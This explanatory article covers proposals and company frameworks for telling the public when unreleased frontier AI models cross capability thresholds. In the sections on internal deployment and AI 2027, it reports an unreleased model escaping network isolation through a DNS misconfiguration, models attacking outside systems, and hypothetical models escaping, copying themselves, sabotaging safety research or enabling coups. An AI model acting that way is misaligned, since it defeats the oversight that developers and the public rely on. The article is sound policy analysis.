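# Telling the Public When Unreleased AI Models Cross Capability Thresholds

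## What the public learns about AI models before their release

Public notification of AI capabilities means telling the public, not only officials, that an AI model has reached a stated level of ability before its release. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They test new models and use them in their own research before customers get access. During that period, outsiders depend mostly on what the companies decide to tell them. In response, former employees, forecasters and policy analysts have proposed since 2024 that companies notify the public during this period, and in 2026 some companies did.

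### From training to release

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, then practises tasks and receives a reward for success (reinforcement learning). Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, during training, and they can test or use a checkpoint while training continues. A model therefore has no single date of creation, which makes it hard to say when it gained a capability.

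OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides the process of releasing a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with few permissions. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitors their behaviour closely. During external deployment, it gives customers access and adds protections against misuse at scale.

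A model can reach much more once it moves from research to internal deployment. OpenAI employees can then give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the same post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a model will not cause catastrophe in its stated use. The company accepts that these slow its releases.

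Internal deployment here means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Researchers disagree about whether the term should include models available to outsiders. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that earlier work reserves it for systems available only to the developer. They prefer to count any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. Their definition suits an auditor, who would want to know about a released model that rewrites its developer's training code. A public notice concerns only the models that outsiders cannot yet use.

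Keeping a model in-house prevents misuse by customers, a large source of danger, but several other risks remain. Someone could steal the weights and run a copy outside the developer's monitoring. An insider could use a highly capable model for private ends without anyone outside the developer noticing. The model could also act in ways nobody intended. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), for example, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. IT之家 reports that on September 20, 2026, a research model still in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS (the internet's address system), got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

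The remaining danger is that a model helps to build its successor. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety findings, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the next model's training data. They do not claim that this has happened. If it did, the harm would begin before release and carry over into later products.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

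A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says a model could cause severe harm or needs stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the policy in which a developer publishes its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them with capability thresholds.

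OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first it had placed at this level.

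Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, as quoted by METR, defines the CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, so this definition is an example of the thresholds the company has set and may not be its current wording.

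Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR's comparison uses version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In that version, a model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a baseline without generative AI.

If companies used these definitions in public announcements, a newspaper reader could understand OpenAI's and Anthropic's with a little help, but Google DeepMind's would mean little without knowing the scenarios and what counts as severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that this problem is common. All twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"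 without measurable conditions.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as testing. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes what the company calls a holistic judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. An announcement that a model has reached a threshold can therefore mean that the company has seen the dangerous ability, or only that it could not show the ability was absent, and citizens would want to know which.

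### What the developers promise to publish

The main vehicle for telling the public is the system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards and that developers usually publish at release. OpenAI's promise is the most explicit. In the *Preparedness Framework* it undertakes to release information about its results "for major deployments". This is to include:

- the scope of the testing and the capability evaluations in each area;
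- the reasoning behind the decision to deploy, with any other context that was decisive;
- for a model beyond the High threshold, the safeguards.

OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. The passage gives no deadline and does not define "major".

It is arguable whether the promise covers a model used only internally. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists "significant agents deployed only internally" among the deployments it must assess, provided they substantially advance the frontier, so an internal deployment could in principle count as a major one. But the company's other statements suggest that it reports at launch. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would publish its findings "with each frontier model release". In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it says it publishes details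 in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". That framework applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The natural reading is that OpenAI must report to the public at launch but need not do so earlier.

That position remained in place into the autumn of 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote on May 28 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and when it classified Astra in September, it linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The position may soon change, since eWeek reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

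The gap matters most at Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale. If a model under development reaches that level, OpenAI commits to applying safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and to halting development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the public. The framework does require one public statement that need not wait for a release. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, it must publicly acknowledge the change.

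Google and Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's commitment is one that all three companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. They agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. This commitment, too, applies only on release, so it doesn't cover models used only internally. A company's own framework can go further. Anthropic built version 3.0 of its policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, so it can also report on a model's risks outside a system card. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results, and a large jump in cyber capability, for its Mythos model before releasing it, but they found no standard procedure for transparent reporting on internally deployed models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks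 that cover internal use, but publishing a policy on internal models doesn't tell people what a particular model can do.

Written promises have also left companies latitude in practice. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI issued no system card at all for GPT-4.1. Some defended Google by arguing that the White House commitments did not specifically require the report to appear alongside the model. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic received the highest mark, 34%, and the median was 18%. Low marks are not surprising, since the criteria come from industries like aviation and nuclear power that have decades of practice, and the study graded documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues objected in particular to phrases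 such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that objection holds despite both caveats, because such wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

The public gained another source of information in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the first assessments will concentrate on models during training and internal use, a period that system cards tend to miss. One of the four, Apollo Research, plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access narrow. None of the assessors can read the company's internal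 Slack, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo's reports will also address whether models tried to subvert their developers and whether anyone would have caught them, which is valuable but does not amount to announcing that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The disclosure lag

The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first appearing inside a company and the public learning of it. The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the group's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he put the typical lag at "~3-9 months". He called this a guess and gave no data. He also said the essay had sat in his drafts for a year, so the figure may describe an earlier state of the industry.

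Better numbers are hard to get because outsiders can't see most parts of the lag. Suppose a capability first exists at time *t₀*, the company's tests detect it at *t₁*, the company decides that it crosses a threshold at *t₂*, and the public hears at *t₃*. The lag is *t₃* − *t₀*, but outsiders normally see only *t₃*. Even the company may not know *t₀*. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools can later draw out more.

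A duty to notify can therefore shorten only part of the lag. If the duty begins when the company formally decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it can shorten only the time from *t₂* to *t₃*, and a company can postpone *t₂* by asking for more tests. If it begins with preliminary evidence, it can shorten more of the lag but produces more false alarms. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer, wants disclosure closer to *t₁*, when companies notice a capability. Charnock and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Under that rule, the public figures would never be more than about three months old, at least for what the benchmarks measure.

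Google took weeks to publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results after the public already had access to the model. That differs from a delay in telling the public about a model that has not been released.

Kokotajlo also expected the lag to grow. He predicted that the leaders of a project to build AGI would keep the system secret for longer, even as they used it to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A partial counterexample came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* told the public that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold. One such case does not refute him, because any capability that a company had successfully kept secret would be missing from the record.

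### What a notice is not

A public notice only tells people that a model exists and what it can do, while a release lets them use it. Arguments about notice often go wrong because people confuse it with something else, most often release. Anthropic's early disclosure about Mythos shows that a company can tell the public about a model without releasing it.

Publishing a model's weights goes further than ordinary release, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo writes that he used to think about openness too simply, as a spectrum from open-sourced weights and code to near-total secrecy. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, without terrorists having access to the weights. A notice that a model has crossed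 a capability threshold would not give attackers the model, although they might learn from it that the model is worth stealing.

An incident report describes an event, whereas a notice that a model has crossed a threshold describes what the model can do. OpenAI's August post contained some of each, discussing both the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's systems attacked an outside firm, and the early evidence about Astra. A model may cross a threshold without harming anyone, and a much weaker model may cause an accident. The audience can also differ, since OpenAI says it will send reportable incidents to "appropriate authorities", which need not mean the public.

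The remaining alternative is confidential briefing, which companies and governments may well find most comfortable. Charnock and colleagues favour giving the public high-level or redacted summaries while regulators and trusted auditors see the sensitive detail. SB 53 already provides for quarterly summaries to the state on the risks of internal use. Officials who know about a capability can inspect the developer or prepare defences. Kokotajlo is concerned about what happens if only officials know. He expects AGI developers to involve the White House and leave out almost everyone else, and he compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

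## The proposals of 2024 and 2025

### Letting employees warn the public

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

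The signatories said that developers knew much more than outsiders about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, "and none with civil ...", and they did not trust every company to share it voluntarily. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold a developer accountable to the public, they argued, but broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower protections offered little help because they focus on illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

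They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits that have already vested.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let employees raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
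- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under these principles, an employee could tell the public at any time that she thought her company was being careless. She would find it harder to tell the public that a particular unreleased model had crossed a capability threshold, because the company would probably treat that as confidential. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. If there wasn't one, they wanted employees to remain free to go directly to the public.

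Whistleblower protection would protect people who give warnings, but it would not oblige anyone to give one. The public would hear about a model only if an employee knew about it, found it alarming and was willing to risk their career. An impressive capability that worried nobody inside the company would stay secret. When someone did give a warning, the public would get one person's account, which the company could dispute without releasing its test results.

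### Announcing the fact but not the method

Four months later, Kokotajlo turned to what the companies themselves should announce. He and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center think tank, proposed four measures in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in late September. They presented transparency as something people on both sides of that debate could support.

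Ball and Kokotajlo agreed that no one knew much about where AI was heading. Some forecasters expected its effects over the next decade to resemble those of word processing, others those of the internet, and others expected AI to become generally more capable than people. Ball and Kokotajlo thought transparency had less downside than other possible regulations. That seems right if forecasts differ this much, because information about new models is useful whichever forecast is correct, while a limit on development could be a serious mistake.

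The leading companies had all said that AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo's main argument was that people cannot deliberate about something when they have no idea what it is. A misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. They also thought a company could conceivably build a system of world-changing ability almost entirely in secret, known only to its own staff and perhaps senior US government officials.

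The four measures were:

- disclosure of capabilities in models still under development;
- disclosure of the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow, often in a document called a model spec;
- publication of safety cases, with redactions, for the public and scientists to discuss;
- legal protection for whistleblowers.

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that governments could require each of these or companies could adopt them voluntarily, and that each would be worth having on its own.

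The first proposed measure is to notify the public when a developer first observes that a model has reached "a novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. This calls for early notice, because a company may observe a capability long before it finishes a system card or decides on a release. But the capability must also count under the safety plan. Suppose a model passes a difficult hacking test on March 1, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides on March 22 that the model has crossed the threshold. The wording could support either date as the trigger for notice, and Ball and Kokotajlo gave no deadline in days.

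Relying on each company's own plan is practical because the notices can start before anyone agrees on a national list of dangerous capabilities, and the companies already run many of the tests. But each company then decides what it will have to announce. A developer with no threshold for persuasion would have nothing to report, however persuasive its model became. Three of the published frameworks that METR compared had no capability thresholds at all, so the measure would not have required any notices under them. A company could also raise a threshold shortly before one of its models reached it.

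The word "novel" is also unclear. If one company announces that its model can plan and carry out cyberattacks, and a rival's model reaches the same level a month later, the capability is new to the rival but not to the world. Citizens would still have reason to care, because thieves could steal the weights from either company. Ball and Kokotajlo did not say whether the rival would have to notify the public.

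They did specify that the company would share only the fact that it had attained the capability, and could keep the method to itself. This protects its trade secrets and gives rivals less to copy. A notice could then be as short as one sentence, for instance that a developer has trained a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. Readers would learn that the capability exists, but not how reliable the result was, who was using the model or what safeguards the company had applied.

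Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal government's AI Safety Institute could help make the disclosure, in which case the developer could stay anonymous. Anonymity would presumably make companies more willing to report, though there are so few frontier developers that people could often guess which one it was.

The other three measures would fill some of these gaps. The published safety cases were meant to let outside scientists look for mistakes, and would not need regulators' approval. Because they would cover internal models, they could reach the public before release. The model spec would let people tell whether a model's odd behaviour was intended, and more readers could spot flaws in the instructions. Ball and Kokotajlo also considered it a basic democratic right to know what principles an AI system follows once government and the economy depend on it. Whistleblowers could reveal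 that a company had crossed a threshold and kept quiet. The two agreed on whistleblower protection even in SB 1047, whose final provisions on it they thought "reasonably close to the ideal".

In the article, Ball and Kokotajlo allowed for trade secrets but did not discuss what attackers might learn from a notice or what would happen after a false alarm. Both risks matter more for the first measure than for the others, because the company would issue the notice when it first observed a capability, while it was still unsure.

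### The case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo called for much more than a notice in his April 2025 AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI. He still recommended the four measures, but added others that would make it hard for a company to hide its most advanced work.

His reasons start from a prediction that a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the newest AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to dismiss. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He expected arguments about AGI to have similar stakes but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation, because scientists have no laws of cognition comparable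 to the laws of physics.

Many of the decisions would also be political. The company's lawyers might want AGI to help them defeat lawsuits, and its communications staff might want to use it against critics. Someone would have to decide whether the AI should side with the company or the government in a conflict between them, and what to do if its findings embarrassed the people in charge. Technical expertise does not qualify anyone to settle these questions alone, so there is a case for informing a wider audience even if outsiders are not better engineers.

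The essay also gives a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would be enough. Kokotajlo expected even a power-hungry company to bring in the President, for fear that an employee might otherwise tell him. Once he knew and approved, he would be inclined to see anyone who spoke out as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the story. An employee who took her concerns to the government might therefore find that the people with the power to act were already part of the project, whereas regular reports to the public do not depend on finding a sympathetic official.

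Kokotajlo first wanted chief executives to pledge not to train AGI in secret. They would state that secret training may turn out to be impossible, but that it would be unsafe and unethical if possible. The conditional wording makes the pledge easy to sign for an executive who thinks such secrecy unrealistic, but it also means that signing commits them to little. Kokotajlo did not define how much a company would have to conceal to break the pledge.

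He therefore paired it with reporting requirements, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could impose. He gave these as examples:

- Once a company's models achieve a certain score on chosen benchmarks, it posts a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- It gives at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model that it is still using internally, under heavy monitoring, so that they can look for dangerous behaviour and do alignment research.
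- It publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites public comment. Employees may post their own opinions of it, including critical ones, without having the company vet them first.

With the leaderboard, unlike the 2024 notice, a company would have to decide only once that a model had reached the trigger. The public could then follow the scores as they rose, with no argument about whether each improvement was novel or major. However, Kokotajlo did not name the benchmarks or the score, and a company would still report its own results.

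Outside access could help with that problem. Researchers would use the model through an API, as customers do, and would never have its weights. If a company posted misleading scores, some of ten thousand users would probably notice. With that many users, little about the model could be kept secret anyway. But outside access would also create ten thousand accounts that someone could steal or misuse. It would be close to a limited release, so a company holding back a model because it was dangerous would have reason to object.

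Kokotajlo had once opposed this kind of openness. He had believed that it would intensify the race to AGI, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He gave three reasons for changing his mind. First, he now thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so an announcement would not speed them up much, though other researchers dispute this. Second, he had treated openness as all or nothing and overlooked the compromises in between. Third, he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough. He used to think the solution was for good people to reach AGI first, but had come to believe that even they would face strong temptations to abuse it.

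He admitted that his measures had drawbacks, including that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thought companies and officials would exaggerate this drawback, since the Chinese government would probably find out through spying anyway. He expected the measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to examining safety cases and studying the models. That range is a guess, and so broad that we can infer little from it except that very few people do this work inside the companies. He also acknowledged that the same small and biased group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from a more representative range of people. He said he was not confident in his account of the problem, and he was even less confident in his particular recommendations.

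### *AI 2027* and the fear of seizures of power

The same month, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how such a project might unfold. Its scenario was written as a forecast, and the paper states that it is not a recommendation. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses a model, Agent-1, for its own AI research before releasing it to customers. With Agent-1's help, the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would otherwise.

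OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after several competitors have matched its older public model. The public therefore learns what Agent-1 can do when competition makes a release worthwhile for OpenBrain, and that timing has little to do with when people need to know. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a successor, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. Its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the tests do not show whether it would. Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure seems to apply to a finding like this, if OpenBrain's safety plan covered the ability. The scenario shows what the forecasters feared the public would miss, though it is not evidence about what real companies will do.

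Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* described the world the forecasters would prefer, one prepared for very rapid AI progress. In it, companies disclose their internal capabilities and publish detailed safety cases. If outsiders find a safety case too weak, the company refrains from developing or deploying better AI. Government agencies and nonprofits regularly interview the companies' top researchers, so that officials do not have to rely on written reports alone. Companies also estimate how much AI is speeding up their research, using staff surveys and uplift studies, which measure how much AI assistance improves people's work.

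Those estimates would add information that a list of dangerous capabilities can leave out. A model might double the speed at which its developer produces the next model without helping anyone build a weapon. As a proposal for notices, though, the group's list is incomplete because it has no trigger or deadline. The group left detailed recommendations for governments and companies to its next project.

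The proposal was also meant to make it practically impossible for a chief executive or a president to use AGI to seize control. It called for logging and monitoring all of these leaders' queries to the models. Its reading list included *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which makes the argument at length. People who seize power have historically needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. If only a few people knew about such systems and controlled them, others would have little chance to object in time. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power, what their models can do and what instructions the models follow. It also recommends giving several independent parties access to the capabilities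 themselves, since people who merely know about a powerful AI may have no means of resisting it.

### Informing the government instead

Notifying the public is one way to prevent a small group from secretly gaining power. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worried about the same danger but preferred a different solution. They wrote for Apollo Research, later one of OpenAI's outside assessors. They thanked Kokotajlo for his feedback but would tell the public much less than he would.

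One proposal was based on the expectation that companies would keep some of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems were in use. A promise to publish a system card at release would never take effect for those systems, so companies would instead write the card before internal deployment began. A team inside the company would test the model and report to an oversight board made up of independent experts or, for the most advanced systems, government officials. The board would decide whether staff could use the model and for what, and would pass information to selected people outside the team.

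Those people would be employees cleared to use the model and, where national security was at stake, a government agency. The agency would receive the system card, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the rules on who may use the model and, in some circumstances, a safety case. It could then help draw up emergency plans and, in high-stakes cases, veto some of the company's decisions. Stix and colleagues based much of this on American rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, under which companies must give regulators safety information before a product reaches the market.

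For the general public, they saw good reasons to provide "minimal or only high-level information", partly to avoid encouraging a race. A company might publish its capability thresholds, describe its oversight procedures and name its board members. Citizens would learn what the company had promised to do when a model crossed a threshold, but not necessarily that a model had crossed one. Ball and Kokotajlo would tell them this, so the two proposals conflict on the central question of whether to notify the public of a crossing.

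The choice between telling the government and telling the public depends largely on whether one trusts the government agency. A regulator with the full test results can do more than a citizen who has read one sentence in a newspaper, and telling only the regulator exposes fewer secrets. Telling the government is a good defence if the danger is that a company's leaders will misuse their AI, but a poor one in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the White House helps keep the secret. Stix and colleagues also proposed secure channels for whistleblowers, including an anonymous platform run by an independent third party, but its reports would go to the oversight board and, where necessary, to government agencies.

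They addressed their recommendations to companies and gave them reasons to agree. In exchange for information, a government could provide better protection against spies, reliable energy or faster permits. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases a court or regulator could interpret "deploy" to include use inside the company. That could bring some existing duties into force earlier, but it would not create a duty to notify citizens. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that the law still required little disclosure about internal development and use, and that most obligations began at external release. Public notice would therefore depend on companies agreeing to it or legislators requiring it.

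### From notices to open research

Kokotajlo's group published its detailed recommendations, titled *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the recommended course, Plan A, as a wish list and a road map, whereas *AI 2027* made predictions. Plan A centers on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, which Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* compares to arms control.

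Under Plan A, the public would no longer depend on a company to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo explained the principle of "total research transparency", under which AI projects would publish almost everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. The proposal he and Ball made in 2024 had specifically let companies keep their methods secret. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods too, on the theory that they race to find better algorithms largely because they can keep those algorithms from rivals.

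The plan separates the data centres that serve customers from those that companies use for research. Weights could move from the research centres to the ones that serve customers, but weights, some training data and a little other sensitive information could not leave the data centres. Other material from the research centres, including code and the written reasoning of the AI systems, could leave on request and would then go into a public database. To further protect the weights, the plan would cap the flow of data to the public at about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief would need almost two months to copy a five-terabyte file of weights, even using the whole connection. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

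This would give outsiders much better evidence than a notice, because they could repeat a company's tests, question its interpretation and watch a capability develop during training. But the methods would also spread. The planners roughly guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 47% if the US and China released only redacted reports and 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. They say they are not security experts and would like those who are to make their own estimates. They accept the leakage because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and expect regulation to improve when independent scientists can check the evidence. They also concede that companies might avoid some safety research if they could not hide embarrassing results.

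Notices would still be of some use if research were open, because most citizens will never search a database of training records and would need someone to tell them when a result mattered. Open research also depends on an agreement between two rival governments and on inspectors in their data centres, whereas a company could adopt Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure by itself.

### The proposals side by side

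| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Audience | Channel | Whether binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | An employee's concern about risk | The concern; confidential facts as a last resort | Board, regulators, an independent body and the public | An anonymous process, or the employee's own public statement | Voluntary commitment by companies |
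| Time, first measure | First observation of a "novel and major capability" under the company's own safety plan | The fact of the capability, without the method | The public | Left open; possibly the AI Safety Institute, without the company's name | Either law or voluntary commitment |
| AI Futures Project, essay on secret AGI | For the leaderboard, an agreed benchmark score | Internal scores and a safety case, plus access to models | The public, and at least 10,000 researchers for access | Company leaderboard, published documents and monitored API | Voluntary commitments, regulation or executive orders |
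| AI Futures Project, *What you can do about AI 2027* | No specific event | Internal capabilities, research speed-ups and safety cases | Governments and the public | Company reports and interviews with researchers | Left open |
| Stix and colleagues | Planned internal deployment, with stricter measures above capability thresholds | System card, test results and usage rules; for the public, an outline of governance | Cleared staff and government agencies; the public to a limited extent | The company's oversight board | Voluntary commitment by companies |
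| Plan A of AI 2040 | No trigger, because publication is continuous | Nearly all research, but not model weights | Everyone | Public database and paid access to research data centres | Binding under a US–China agreement |

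## What should set off a notice

A rule about public notices has to say when a company must give one. A model's release is the most convenient time, because companies already run safety tests and write system cards then, but Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* that it is a bad choice. His post appeared on August 27, 2025, on the forum LessWrong and on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers everything that companies might have to disclose about safety, not just capability notices.

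### The trouble with waiting for release

Companies are usually in a great hurry to release models, and a release is already complicated. Greenblatt wrote that if staff must finish a report before a model can launch, they will be under heavy pressure to finish on time, even if they do it badly. Safety researchers will also use their time inefficiently because they have to rush the work.

Greenblatt thought that most of the risk probably came from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have very likely been using it, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule that applies only at release may also spread the misconception that a model is safe until customers get it. He worried that even people who knew better would act as if that were true.

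Such a rule would also produce no information about a model that its developer never released. Greenblatt thought this would be most serious if internal models became far more capable than public ones, either because companies had grown more secretive or because AI was speeding up their research. A commenter on the post warned that requiring risk assessments before release could also discourage companies from releasing models at all.

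An obvious remedy is to require disclosure before internal deployment instead, as Stix and colleagues proposed for system cards, so that the information comes before most of the risk. But Greenblatt expected this to make the rush even worse, and he thought the details would be hard to get right as companies trained and used their models in more complicated ways. He also expected companies to resist describing unreleased models, especially if their rivals did not have to. He conceded that tying disclosure to release might still be the best feasible option, because building it into another process may be too hard.

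### Five alternatives to release

| Trigger | Who measures | What counts as crossing | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the developer's safety framework | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Senior staff decide that the model meets the written definition | The company changes the definition or postpones the decision |
| Score on an agreed benchmark | The developer, or an outside body that keeps the questions secret | The model reaches a fixed score | The company tests the model half-heartedly, or the benchmark becomes too easy |
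| Gap between internal and released models | The developer, testing both | The internal model leads by a stated amount | The company stretches the meaning of "much more capable" or of "released" |
| Fixed calendar | No measurement needed | The date arrives | The capability appears just after a report |
| Measure taken during training | The developer's training staff | Computing power or prediction error passes a set value | The model gains its new abilities in a way the measure does not register |

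### A company's own thresholds

Safety frameworks consist largely of companies' promises to take certain steps when a model crosses a threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls these promises if-then commitments. Telling the public could be one of the promised steps.

Most of the 166 specialists who took part in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) agreed that a company should publicly disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. The researchers had invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements. The survey may exaggerate support for thresholds, because the researchers never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and acknowledge that the survey may have implied they were.

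The respondents did not want companies to set the thresholds alone. They cited conflicts of interest and the danger that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

A company can also change its rules shortly before they start to matter. In May 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* accused Anthropic of doing this. About a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, the company had narrowed the security requirement. Its defences no longer had to stop weight theft by employees who had any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. Anthropic changed a safeguard, not a capability threshold, but a company could revise a threshold just as easily.

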